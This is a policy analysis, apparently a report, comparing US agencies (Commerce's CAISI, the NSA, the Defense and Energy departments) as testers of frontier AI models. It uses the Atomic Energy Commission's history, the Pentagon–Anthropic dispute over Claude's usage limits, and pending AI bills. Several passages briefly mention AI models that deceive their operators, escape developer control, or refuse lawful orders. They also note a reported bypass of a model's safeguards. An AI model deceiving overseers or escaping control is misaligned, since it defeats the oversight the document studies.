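An overseer has a conflict of interest if its main work benefits from having more of the technology it oversees or fewer limits on it. Its staff may be entirely honest, but a finding of danger works against the agency's interests, so its leaders have a reason to doubt the finding, soften it or withhold it. This conflict affects agencies that are responsible for building up an industry and want its products to reach the market, as well as agencies that need a product for their own work and want it soon and without restrictions. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and used nuclear technology to make weapons.

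### The commission that promoted and regulated reactors

The commission had almost no private nuclear industry to regulate until 1954, when Congress let companies build and run reactors under licenses from the commission. Congress also expected the commission to help the industry grow. The commission offered to share the cost of early reactors with utilities, and in 1957 the Price-Anderson Act lowered the risk for investors by setting rules for insurance and liability. The same five commissioners therefore encouraged companies to build reactors and decided whether the reactors were safe.

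The conflict became public over Fermi 1, a reactor in Monroe County, Michigan. *U.S. Federal Oversight of Nuclear Reactors by NRC, DOE, and DoD* (Ponangi and Lutz, 2025) describes how a group of utilities applied in 1956 to build it. The commission's advisers on reactor safety warned in an internal report that they had too little information to be sure the reactor could operate there "without public hazard". The commission withheld the report from the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy and from Michigan's governor. Its chairman, Lewis Strauss, attended the groundbreaking while the license application was still under review, and the commission issued a conditional construction permit.

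The safety advisers did their job by writing down their doubts about a project that the commission plainly wanted. The officials above them, who could decide who saw the report, were the ones who failed. An honest testing unit is therefore not enough if people with an interest in the result control who sees its findings.

The Joint Committee's staff came up with three reforms: public hearings on construction permits, publication of reactor safety reports, and separation of regulation from promotion. Congress adopted the first two in 1957. The staff, and the commission in a 1961 study, thought it was too early to separate the two functions because commercial nuclear power was so new. Their caution was reasonable because a new regulator would have needed specialists in a field that had few. People now make a similar argument for leaving AI testing with whichever agency already has the experts.

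Critics also accused the commission of misleading the public about radioactive fallout from its bomb tests. James Erwin, for example, recently charged that it lied about the explosions in Nevada. The commission needed the tests to develop weapons, and public alarm could have stopped them, yet it was also one of the public's main sources of information about their dangers. This conflict came from the commission's own use of the technology and would have existed even without commercial reactors.

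By the early 1970s President Richard Nixon was proposing to split the commission. In 1973 its director of regulation, L. Manning Muntzing, told Congress that nearly everyone who had studied the problem wanted a separate regulator eventually, and that it was time to create one. The Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 abolished the commission and gave licensing to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Developing and promoting nuclear energy went to an agency that later became part of the Department of Energy.

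Congress did not apply this separation to the government's own reactors. The Department of Energy still authorizes the research reactors it owns, and the president can exempt military reactors from licensing. In May 2025 Trump told the Nuclear Regulatory Commission to speed up its review of designs that the Department of Energy or the Department of Defense had already tested, and to consider only risks "not already addressed" by them. Even an independent regulator can miss what a user overlooked if it has to accept the user's tests. CAISI would have the same problem if it led AI oversight but had to accept the NSA's results without checking them.

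Civilians ran the Atomic Energy Commission for its entire existence, and this removed neither conflict.

### The Department of Defense as a customer

The Department of Defense buys frontier models and is under orders, including a presidential memorandum of June 2026, to adopt them quickly. ExecutiveGov reports that the department's main AI office, recently renamed the Super Intelligence Office, has the mission of creating an "SI-First" military, and that the department's generative AI platform, GenAI.mil, had 1.7 million users. If the department also led pre-deployment evaluations, finding a model unsafe could delay work that its own leaders had promised to speed up.

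The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows how the department has treated a developer's limits on a model. The most detailed public record is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Defense and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a two-year agreement with the department worth up to $200 million. By January 2026, Anthropic's terms for the department allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these terms and could not directly see how the department used the model.

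In the fall of 2025 the Defense Department told Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow Claude "for all lawful uses". The company gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude could not yet carry out such warfare reliably, and that AI made possible kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Hegseth ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its contracts for AI services.

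Hegseth met Amodei on February 24. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that no vendor would hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on February 27 to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of defense work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply the model without restrictions. The court later pointed out that these threats were inconsistent, since the designation treated the company as a danger to national security and using the Act treated it as essential.

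Amodei refused publicly on February 26. The next day Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation on March 3 relied on a four-page memorandum by Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering. Michael wrote that the risk had increased when Anthropic insisted on terms stricter than the law, and that the company had grown more hostile in the press. On March 4 he emailed Amodei that he thought they were "very close" on their draft contract.

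Hegseth had used two laws, so the case went to two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked one designation on March 26, and the government appealed a week later, as Anthropic (2026) noted in its brief to the other court. In her final ruling on August 27, Lin found that Anthropic did not fit the description in the law, which covers the risk that "an adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. She also found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its speech. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose inner workings are hard to inspect. Lin accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked.

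The federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one on September 25, in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains that the law in this case is broader, covering the risk that "any person" will sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas held that training Claude to refuse certain tasks counted as manipulation, even without a bad motive. He found "no reason to doubt" Anthropic's noble intentions, according to the opinion as quoted in ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

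Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She did not think the law was aimed at "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as quoted in ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). The majority said it did not disagree with the California ruling. The two rulings are easy to reconcile on the two statutes but harder on the Constitution, since the majority rejected Anthropic's free speech claim and Lin upheld one. The department can bar Claude from its own systems and from contractors' work for it, but other agencies may still use the model.

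On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on November 18, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

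The department has a good argument as a customer, because a commander can't plan an operation around a model that might refuse a task. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who had filed a brief on the government's side, criticized the California ruling in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026). He thinks Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a critical system keeps control over lawful military uses.

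A safety overseer should usually count a model's refusals as a safeguard, but a military customer may see them as a defect. In October, 17 former national security officials warned the appeals court that developers could not keep their safety commitments if "any safeguard DOD dislikes" could lead to a designation. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* lists a former Director of National Intelligence and two former national security advisers among the officials. The officials may overstate the danger, since the law requires formal findings before a designation. Still, a company deciding how cautious to make its next model now has a reason to consider what its largest government customer would prefer.

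The conflict is more concrete in the Super Intelligence Force, because Michael is supposed to build its system for reporting incidents. A developer whose model misbehaves would report to the official who cited a developer's behavior in the press as evidence of a security risk. Companies therefore have good reason to be careful about what they tell the department, although nothing in the dispute suggests that it would falsify a test.

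### The NSA as defender and attacker

The NSA protects the government's classified networks and breaks into foreign ones. If it finds a flaw in widely used software, it can tell the maker, which helps everyone who uses the software, including the agency's targets. Or it can keep the flaw secret and exploit it, leaving Americans exposed until someone else finds it. The best-known example is EternalBlue, a tool for breaking into Windows computers that the NSA reportedly used for years before it warned Microsoft. The tool leaked in 2017, and hackers used it to spread the WannaCry worm, which disrupted British hospitals.

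Under rules that the White House published in 2017, the NSA decides with other agencies, including the Commerce Department, whether to disclose a flaw or keep it secret. Civilian agencies have less influence over which models count as covered frontier models, because the NSA's director designates those himself.

A model that finds software flaws raises the same conflict on a much larger scale. The Congressional Research Service notes that the review period is meant to give agencies time to examine models for both offensive and defensive uses. The same weeks of testing could find flaws for banks to fix or for the NSA to exploit. This is a practical concern because the NSA has reportedly used Mythos against Chinese networks.

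The Atomic Energy Commission's conflict of interest made it too lenient toward reactors, but the NSA could err in either direction. A powerful hacking model is most useful to the NSA when few others have it, so the agency might set the threshold low and prefer longer delays before release. It might also say little about what a model found if a full account would lead software companies to fix vulnerabilities the agency was using. Its defensive mission gives it a reason to disclose more, and General Rudd's reported alarm about classified networks suggests he takes that mission seriously.

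The NSA's experience as an attacker also makes it better at judging attacks, so its conflict of interest is a weak reason to keep it out of testing. The conflict is a stronger reason not to let the NSA decide alone which models need special handling and who learns about the flaws those models find.

### The Commerce Department as promoter

The Commerce Department has a legal duty to promote American business, and Secretary Lutnick made this part of CAISI's mission when he renamed it in 2025. This gives the department a reason to be lenient toward American models and hard on their foreign competitors. The Atomic Energy Commission was in a similar position after 1954, when it had to both promote and regulate civilian nuclear power.

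CAISI's public reports have focused on Chinese models, which partly fits this pattern, although the White House had asked for those reports. The best evidence against a bias toward industry is that Commerce imposed the June 2026 export controls on Anthropic, the harshest restriction any agency has placed on an American frontier model. But CAISI's tests reportedly had little influence on that decision, so it does not show that the department's leaders would act on an unwelcome finding from their own testers.

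The comparison with the Atomic Energy Commission is limited because the Commerce Department does not share the cost of building models, as the commission did with reactors, and CAISI does not issue licenses. CAISI is also part of NIST, whose reputation depends on accurate measurement. CAISI's conflict of interest would get worse if the government took shares in AI companies, because the government could then lose money whenever a test delayed a release.

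The lawmakers who want to move CAISI for this reason would face the same problem if they chose the Department of Energy. That department inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's work promoting atomic energy, and its talk of a new Manhattan Project suggests that it is similarly enthusiastic about AI.

### Whether a military lead would speed up an arms race

Some people oppose military oversight because they fear it would speed up an arms race with China. This argument is separate from the one about conflicts of interest, since an agency with no stake in buying or selling models could still want to beat a rival. It depends on the assumptions that a defense agency would judge American models partly by what China might build, that this would make the agency accept more risk, and that a civilian agency under the same president would be more careful.

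Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, provide some support for the second assumption. They argue that talk of an AI arms race is leading developers and policymakers to abandon safety standards that engineers developed for nuclear and military systems. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a Manhattan Project engineer who later helped found modern risk analysis. Starr thought that autocracies and military organizations tend to put the welfare of the regime ahead of harm to individuals, while democracies weigh both.

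However, Starr developed his methods during the nuclear arms race with the Soviet Union. He proposed that nuclear power should cause at most about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the level of risk people accept in everyday life. His work shows that a country can set safety limits for a technology while racing to develop it. Khlaaf and West also direct much of their criticism at AI companies and AI safety organizations, which are civilian.

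The assumption that civilians would be more careful is harder to defend. The officials who decided to build the hydrogen bomb were civilians, and a security agency might slow some releases to keep a dangerous capability away from China. AI companies largely set their own pace, and the voluntary tests give neither CAISI nor the NSA much power to change it.

A more plausible version of the arms-race argument is that if the NSA tested all American AI companies' models, Chinese officials might treat those companies as part of the military and speed up China's own programs. But Chinese officials can already see that the Department of Defense buys these models, so the argument is a better objection to how quickly the military adopts AI than to its role in testing.

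### Why the military also wants reliable models

Armed forces have strong reasons to care about safety because their own people may die if a system fails. The Department of Defense has long had engineering standards for eliminating hazards or reducing them to an acceptable level, and Khlaaf and West want it to hold AI to similar standards. The California court found that the department and outside cloud companies tested each new Claude model without Anthropic's supervision before approving it for use. At the appeals court's hearing in May, Judge Katsas worried that a model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box", according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*.

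As a tester, the department would probably take great care to find out whether a model might ignore orders or whether an enemy could tamper with it. But in its dispute with Anthropic, both sides said they wanted reliability and meant different things by it. The department feared that Claude would refuse a lawful order, while Anthropic feared that Claude would follow an order to run weapons and make fatal mistakes, or collect more information about Americans than its users intended. A model that always obeys could therefore pass the department's test and still be dangerous to the public.

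### Which conflict is worst for which danger

No candidate is free of conflicts, but each conflict matters more for some dangers than for others.

| Danger | Overseer with the worst conflict | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Government use of AI for mass surveillance or unreliable weapons | Department of Defense | Treating limits on use as defects |
| Flaws in software that the public relies on | NSA | Keeping useful flaws, or the models that find them, to itself |
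| Criminals or terrorists using a commercial model to make weapons | Commerce Department | Playing down a danger that would delay sales |
| A model that escapes its developer's control | Commerce Department before release; Department of Defense once it depends on the model | Accepting weak evidence of control in order to keep a schedule |

Security agencies have the least conflict of interest over biological and nuclear weapons, since they gain nothing when a commercial model gives the public instructions for making them. They also have good reasons to want models that stay under control, at least until a model becomes important to their own operations. For both risks, the Commerce Department's interest in sales is the greater worry, and a civilian lead agency could easily repeat what happened with Fermi 1.

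The Department of Defense has the most serious conflict when the danger is the government's own use of AI, because the department would be judging itself. A military tester assessing whether a model is safe for surveillance or autonomous weapons would answer to the same secretary who had demanded that the developer allow both. The conflict is less serious at Commerce, which can compare American companies with one another, and at the NSA, whose defensive mission competes with its offensive one.

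## Legal authority and independence

A tester whose parent department has a stake in the results needs some legal protection to report bad news. The Atomic Energy Commission had much of this protection, and CAISI has almost none. Under the 1946 Act, the president needed the Senate's consent to appoint the commission's members and could dismiss them only for stated causes. Because the commission owned most of what it oversaw, it seldom had to ask companies for access.

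CAISI has no founding statute, its director does not need Senate confirmation, and it cannot order anyone to hand over a model or delay a release.

Truman and Eisenhower took the bombs away from the commission despite its legal position, but they had to issue orders to do it, and the commission sometimes argued its case first. White House officials halted CAISI's public reports simply by telling it to stop.

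### CAISI's directors and the White House

Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, lasted four days as CAISI's director in April 2026. Accounts of his departure differ. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that the Commerce Department changed its mind while Burns was still being hired, and chose Chris Fall instead. The Washington Post reported, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The Post's account seems more likely, because the administration was fighting Anthropic in two courts that month and Transformer also attributes the removal partly to hostility toward the company.

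In either version, nobody had to show that Burns had done anything wrong. Past work for an unpopular company would not have been grounds for dismissing an atomic energy commissioner.

Fall had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July, after about three months, and a Commerce Department spokesperson told Mitchell that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, would be acting head. Fall could have resigned for many reasons, so his departure is weaker evidence of political pressure than the removal of Burns, but it left CAISI without a full-time leader through the autumn, when the government was starting its new testing program.

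In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. A White House official quoted in the report CNA carried said coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. The official had a point, since CAISI's results had little influence in June partly because its leaders were not guaranteed a place in the discussions.

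But influence of this kind lasts only as long as the president's staff want it to. The three were supposed to report to two officials, one of whom, Sean Cairncross, lost his post about five weeks after the plan became public. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists told the Associated Press that she hoped for "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such jobs. Even such experts would find it hard to publish a finding that contradicted the president's policy while working in the White House.

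### The suspension of Mythos and Fable

On Friday, June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company now needed a license to provide two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, to any "foreign person" in the world. The restriction covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Anthropic concluded it could comply only by shutting both models down for everyone. The company presumably had no quick way to check every user's nationality.

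The letter followed about 24 hours of scrambling. Security researchers at Amazon had reportedly found a way around the models' safeguards, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Six weeks later, Rasser wrote that it was still unclear what the researchers had found, whether anyone outside Amazon had checked it, and whether Anthropic had been able to respond properly.

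Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and the rules on "deemed exports," under which releasing controlled technology to a foreign national can count as exporting it, even inside the United States. It is unsettled whether the rules cover a model on American servers. A foreign user receives answers but never gets the weights, and according to a Harvard Law Review analysis that Rasser cites, the software never leaves the country. On June 23 Legion LegalTech, one of Anthropic's customers, sued, arguing that the directive went beyond any law the government could plausibly cite.

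According to Transformer, the people who fought over the decision included Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. Lutnick signed the letter but apparently had less influence than the others. Politico's list of officials in the early discussions included Cairncross and the Commerce official in charge of export controls, but nobody from CAISI.

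CAISI apparently had its own recent test results to offer. Fall reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do, and he held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, after the models had gone offline. CAISI also had a marginal role when the government delayed and then approved OpenAI's GPT-5.6.

The same kind of pressure that had ended access also brought it back. Bessent and Wiles pushed the Commerce Department to work with Anthropic on restoring access to the models, while Ryan Baasch, the deputy director of the National Economic Council, pressed for terms that industry would prefer. Eighteen days after the letter, on June 30, the public could use Fable 5 again.

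The government may have been right about the danger. If attackers can get around the safeguards on a model that can break into networks, officials need to act within hours, and an agency that spent a month on hearings would be too slow. But CAISI already knew the model and could have tried to reproduce Amazon's result over a weekend. The department might then have chosen a narrower measure than a worldwide restriction, such as suspending the model's hacking abilities while Anthropic repaired the safeguard.

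Some observers suspected retaliation, because the Department of Defense had been attacking Anthropic since February. Without relying on that theory, Rasser objects that one company's claim determined what everyone else could use, even though no public body had validated it. He thinks the June episode shows that industry can capture the government more easily without a new agency, although opponents of such an agency often warn that industry would capture it.

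A civilian secretary took this drastic step at the urging of other civilians, and no law required him to consult his own department's testers first. The episode gives reason to doubt that civilian administration brings restraint or respect for evidence.

### Writing CAISI into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the *AI Security and Innovation Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) six days after Lutnick's letter. The House Science Committee approved it 29–0 on June 25. The bill would establish CAISI in law within NIST for five years and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation.

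The main text before the House Science Committee, its *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would let the center make voluntary agreements with developers and test their models in classified or unclassified settings, but would give it no power to regulate. The bill's most useful protection is that the White House would have to include the center's director in any interagency process on AI policy. Under that rule, Fall would have had a place in the June discussions. The director could also send assessments directly to the National Security Council.

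The bill does much less for independence. The commerce secretary, acting through the head of NIST, would appoint the director. The director would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal, so the secretary could still remove a director after four days. The director could publish evaluations but would not have to, and officials who wanted evaluations withheld could choose someone who agreed with them.

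Another clause would keep companies' information confidential and bar any government from using it to regulate their activities related to that information. This would encourage companies to be frank with the testers. But it is unclear whether the clause covers test results as well as the documents a company hands over. If it does, the Commerce Department might have more freedom to act on a tip from a rival company than on its own center's tests.

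The committee's main difficulty was money. The bill authorizes $20 million a year, twice CAISI's present appropriation. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte offered an amendment to raise this to $100 million, then withdrew it, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. He also withdrew an amendment to lift the limit of 15 on technical experts hired at special pay rates. The committee did add to CAISI's work. Amendments listed by the House Science Committee require standards for AI agents and assessments of AI systems that carry out AI research. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Transformer that the bill would let CAISI do what it does now, "but maybe a little bit better."

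### A separate office that licenses auditors

Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, also drafted a broader bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would move CAISI out of NIST but keep it in the Commerce Department. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from Trahan's office, the bill would give CAISI $100 million a year for three years and let it charge fees to auditors and large developers.

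Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They would also have to hire an auditor licensed by CAISI to check whether the plan was good enough and whether they were following it. CAISI could revoke the license of an auditor who lacked independence or used obsolete methods. Developers would report serious incidents to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone was in imminent danger of death or serious injury. Breaking these rules could cost up to $1 million a day.

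CAISI would thus become something like a regulator of auditors. That would answer a question Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn raised with the Associated Press about what role government testing plays if companies also hire their own evaluators. At present, a company can limit an outside evaluator's access or end the arrangement. Under the draft, it would have to give the auditor enough access, and the auditor would send its reports to CAISI even if the company disliked them.

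The draft still leaves the release decision with the developer. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* notes that the draft relies on disclosure rather than government approval before release, and Transformer adds that companies would not have to follow their auditors' recommendations. The draft would also override state laws on AI development for three years. Most Democrats found that clause too broad, which left the draft with almost no chance of passing in the outgoing Congress, and its sponsors began trying to pass parts of it separately.

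### The Energy Department's program

Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, would have the Energy Department test frontier AI models. Their bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Congress, 2025), covers any model trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. Developers of these models would have to take part in a classified testing program and hand over code, training data and weights on request. A company that released a model without taking part would be fined at least $1 million a day.

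The bill covers more dangers than Executive Order 14409, including loss of control, models that deceive their operators, and serious erosion of civil liberties. It also directs the department to prepare options for Congress, among them nationalization if superintelligence seems likely. But it sets no standard that models must pass. The department would report its findings, and Congress would decide later whether to create a permanent regulator.

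The Department of Energy has some experience keeping rival companies' secrets. Poneman, a former deputy secretary, points out that the Idaho National Laboratory works on competing reactor designs at the same time, using separate teams and strict confidentiality agreements. An AI testing program would need similar arrangements, especially if it stored several developers' model weights in one place, which would make them an attractive target for spies.

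The bill went to a Senate committee in September 2025, and a June 2026 copy of LegisLetter's *S. 2938* shows no later action. Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that in September Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs.

### A new department or an independent commission

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar's Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would create a much stronger overseer, a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence. It would pause advanced development until the department had staff and rules. The act would cover models trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, according to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*. The department would inspect and approve these models before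 release. It could also order a dangerous system disconnected from the internet or disabled, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*.

The bill has supporters in the industry, including an OpenAI safety researcher and a Google DeepMind engineer. But *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (Cappelletti, 2026) reported that it had long odds in the Republican Congress that received it in September, and both versions went to committee. The bill would give the overseer great authority but little independence, because the president can dismiss a cabinet secretary at any time. A president who disliked a finding about a favored company could replace the secretary who had to act on it.

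None of these bills would create a body like the Atomic Energy Commission, which had several members serving fixed terms. Rasser comes closest, proposing a review agency created by statute, with its own emergency powers and with safeguards against capture by industry. He wants it to apply the same process to every developer and eventually to recognize tests done by allied countries.

A commission of several members would be harder to redirect than CAISI, because removing one person would not replace the whole leadership and members who disagreed could publish dissents. It would also be slower, and vacancies could leave it unable to act. Its members might not get the protection from dismissal that atomic energy commissioners had, because the Supreme Court has recently given presidents more freedom to remove the heads of independent agencies. Congress could still make it harder to suppress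 a finding quietly by requiring Senate confirmation, written reasons for decisions and publication by a deadline, though these rules would not stop a president from dismissing commissioners.

### Leaving it to the NSA or the White House

The NSA already leads classified cyber tests, and the government can keep it in the lead without a new law. The agency has strong expertise in the danger that worries officials most. But its role has as weak a legal basis as CAISI's, since a president can reverse an executive order in a day. The outside assessors that the Federation of American Scientists proposes would check the NSA's work but would not strengthen that legal basis.

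White House coordination, which the Super Intelligence Force now partly handles, has a different advantage because only the president can settle a dispute between the Commerce and Defense departments. In an emergency, it also helps if his advisers already know the facts. The June suspension shows how badly White House coordination can work when no written finding is required before action. Coordination is better suited to settling disagreements between testers than to replacing testing.

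### Prospects in the new Congress

Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November 2026 and take over in January. Bills not passed by then will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a law firm's analysis, finds support in both parties for a compulsory framework for managing the risks of the most advanced models. It warns that divided government makes the scope and timing of any law uncertain, since Trump could veto it.

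In the weeks after the election, Senate Democrats debated how to organize work on AI. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado proposed a select committee on AI, and Chris Van Hollen of Maryland, who was running for majority leader, said, "I do think we need a joint committee." WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reported that Ted Cruz, the Republican who then chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, thought taking AI away from existing committees "makes no sense." But he hoped the parties could agree on catastrophic risks.

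A joint congressional committee on AI would resemble the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, whose power came largely from its own expert staff and its legal right to know what the Atomic Energy Commission was doing. A new committee without such a right would depend on whatever the agencies chose to tell it. It could also come to favor the industry it monitored, as the atomic committee came to favor building more bombs.

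Hickenlooper also wants robust evaluation by third parties. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute supports mandatory audits for every frontier developer, according to WPXI's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*. The auditing provisions of the Obernolte–Trahan draft may therefore survive even if the draft fails.

### One model under four systems

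Suppose a large American company has trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and plans to release it in six weeks. In the company's tests, the model finds serious flaws in software that many banks use and writes working attacks.

| | AI Security and Innovation Act | Draft Great American AI Act | AI Risk Evaluation Act | NSA lead under Executive Order 14409 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the model? | CAISI, if the company agrees | The company and its licensed auditor; CAISI can also evaluate it | The Energy Department | The NSA and other agencies, if the company agrees |
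| Who sees the result? | CAISI's director, who can send it to the White House or publish it | CAISI gets the audit, as do state attorneys general who ask for it; the public gets the company's own report | The company gets a formal report, and Congress gets a summary of all the tests | Officials, and the company "as appropriate" |
| Who can delay release? | Nobody under the bill | A court, if the company breaks the rules | The Energy Department, but only if the company does not cooperate | Nobody under the order |
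| Who hears an appeal? | No special procedure | The courts | No special procedure | No special procedure |

Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, the company could refuse the test and release the model. If it agreed and CAISI found the attacks alarming, the director could write to the National Security Council the same day. The director could not delay the release, so the warning would have no effect unless someone with more power acted on it.

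Under the draft Great American AI Act, much would depend on the company's own published plan. If the plan said that such a model must wait until banks had patched their software, an attorney general could ask a court to stop an early release. The auditor could report that the plan was too lenient, but the company could ignore that advice. A judge would at least hear both sides, which would be an improvement on what happened in June.

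Under the bill, the Energy Department could demand a model's weights and attack the model with the methods that skilled criminals or spies would use. If the department reported that the model could break into most banks, the company could still release it the next day, as long as it had cooperated. An energy secretary who wanted a delay could perhaps keep asking for more material. The company would then have to go to court, because the bill provides no other appeal.

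The NSA's program suits this danger best. The government could have the model for up to 30 days before trusted partners received it, and banks among those partners could start fixing their software before the public release. But the company could decline to take part. If it thought the NSA's director had wrongly designated its model, it could only ask him to reconsider or take the matter to the White House.

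The Commerce Department could still try to use export controls under any of the four systems, so in a crisis officials might repeat what they did in June, whatever the testers had found. To prevent this, Congress would have to set rules for emergency action. A law could require a written finding from a named tester within a day or two, limit how long a suspension could last without review, and give the company a quick hearing before a judge with a security clearance. These rules would work with any choice of tester.

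### A liaison committee for AI

Congress could give a civilian AI tester a liaison body like the Military Liaison Committee of 1946. The body would have the right to be informed and to appeal, but no vote. Its members could come from the NSA, the Department of Defense and perhaps the Energy Department's weapons laboratories.

Congress could keep the committee's subject narrow by listing the test results that CAISI must share, such as whether a model can attack classified networks or explain how to build a nuclear weapon. The committee could also object if CAISI planned to publish something that would help attackers. If the secretary of defense agreed, he could take the objection to the president.

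An appeal would have to work faster than it did in 1946. The Atomic Energy Commission could act while the president considered a complaint, and the delay usually did little harm because few of its decisions took effect overnight. But a published report or the weights of an open-weight model cannot be taken back. CAISI would therefore have to hold a disputed report for a short fixed period, perhaps two weeks, and then be free to publish if the president had not decided. Without that limit, the committee could suppress a report by objecting to it.

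The committee would have less to do on model releases under most of the current bills. In 1946 the military could appeal because the commission made decisions about materials and weapons. If CAISI can only test models, the security agencies can dispute its findings but have no release decision to challenge. Such a committee fits best with an agency like Rasser's, which could restrict a model in an emergency.

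Congress designed the 1946 liaison committee to protect the armed forces from exclusion by a powerful civilian agency, but today the civilian agency is the one at risk of exclusion. The NSA can get models through the voluntary program or buy access to them, while CAISI has no right to see the NSA's results. Any liaison committee should therefore pass information in both directions, as the 1946 committee did. It would give cleared CAISI staff the NSA's test results and let CAISI's director appeal if the NSA withheld them or designated a model on weak evidence.

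The AI Security and Innovation Act would require CAISI's director to consult the secretary of defense and members of the intelligence community, and would let the director take concerns directly to the National Security Council. It would not require the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies to share what they know in return. An amendment requiring them to do so would probably help CAISI more than a larger budget.

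Even a two-way committee would leave the final decision to the president. It could settle honest disagreements between CAISI and the NSA, but it would not help if the White House wanted to suppress a finding. To guard against that, the law would have to require that committees of Congress receive a report of each appeal and its outcome, in classified form where necessary.
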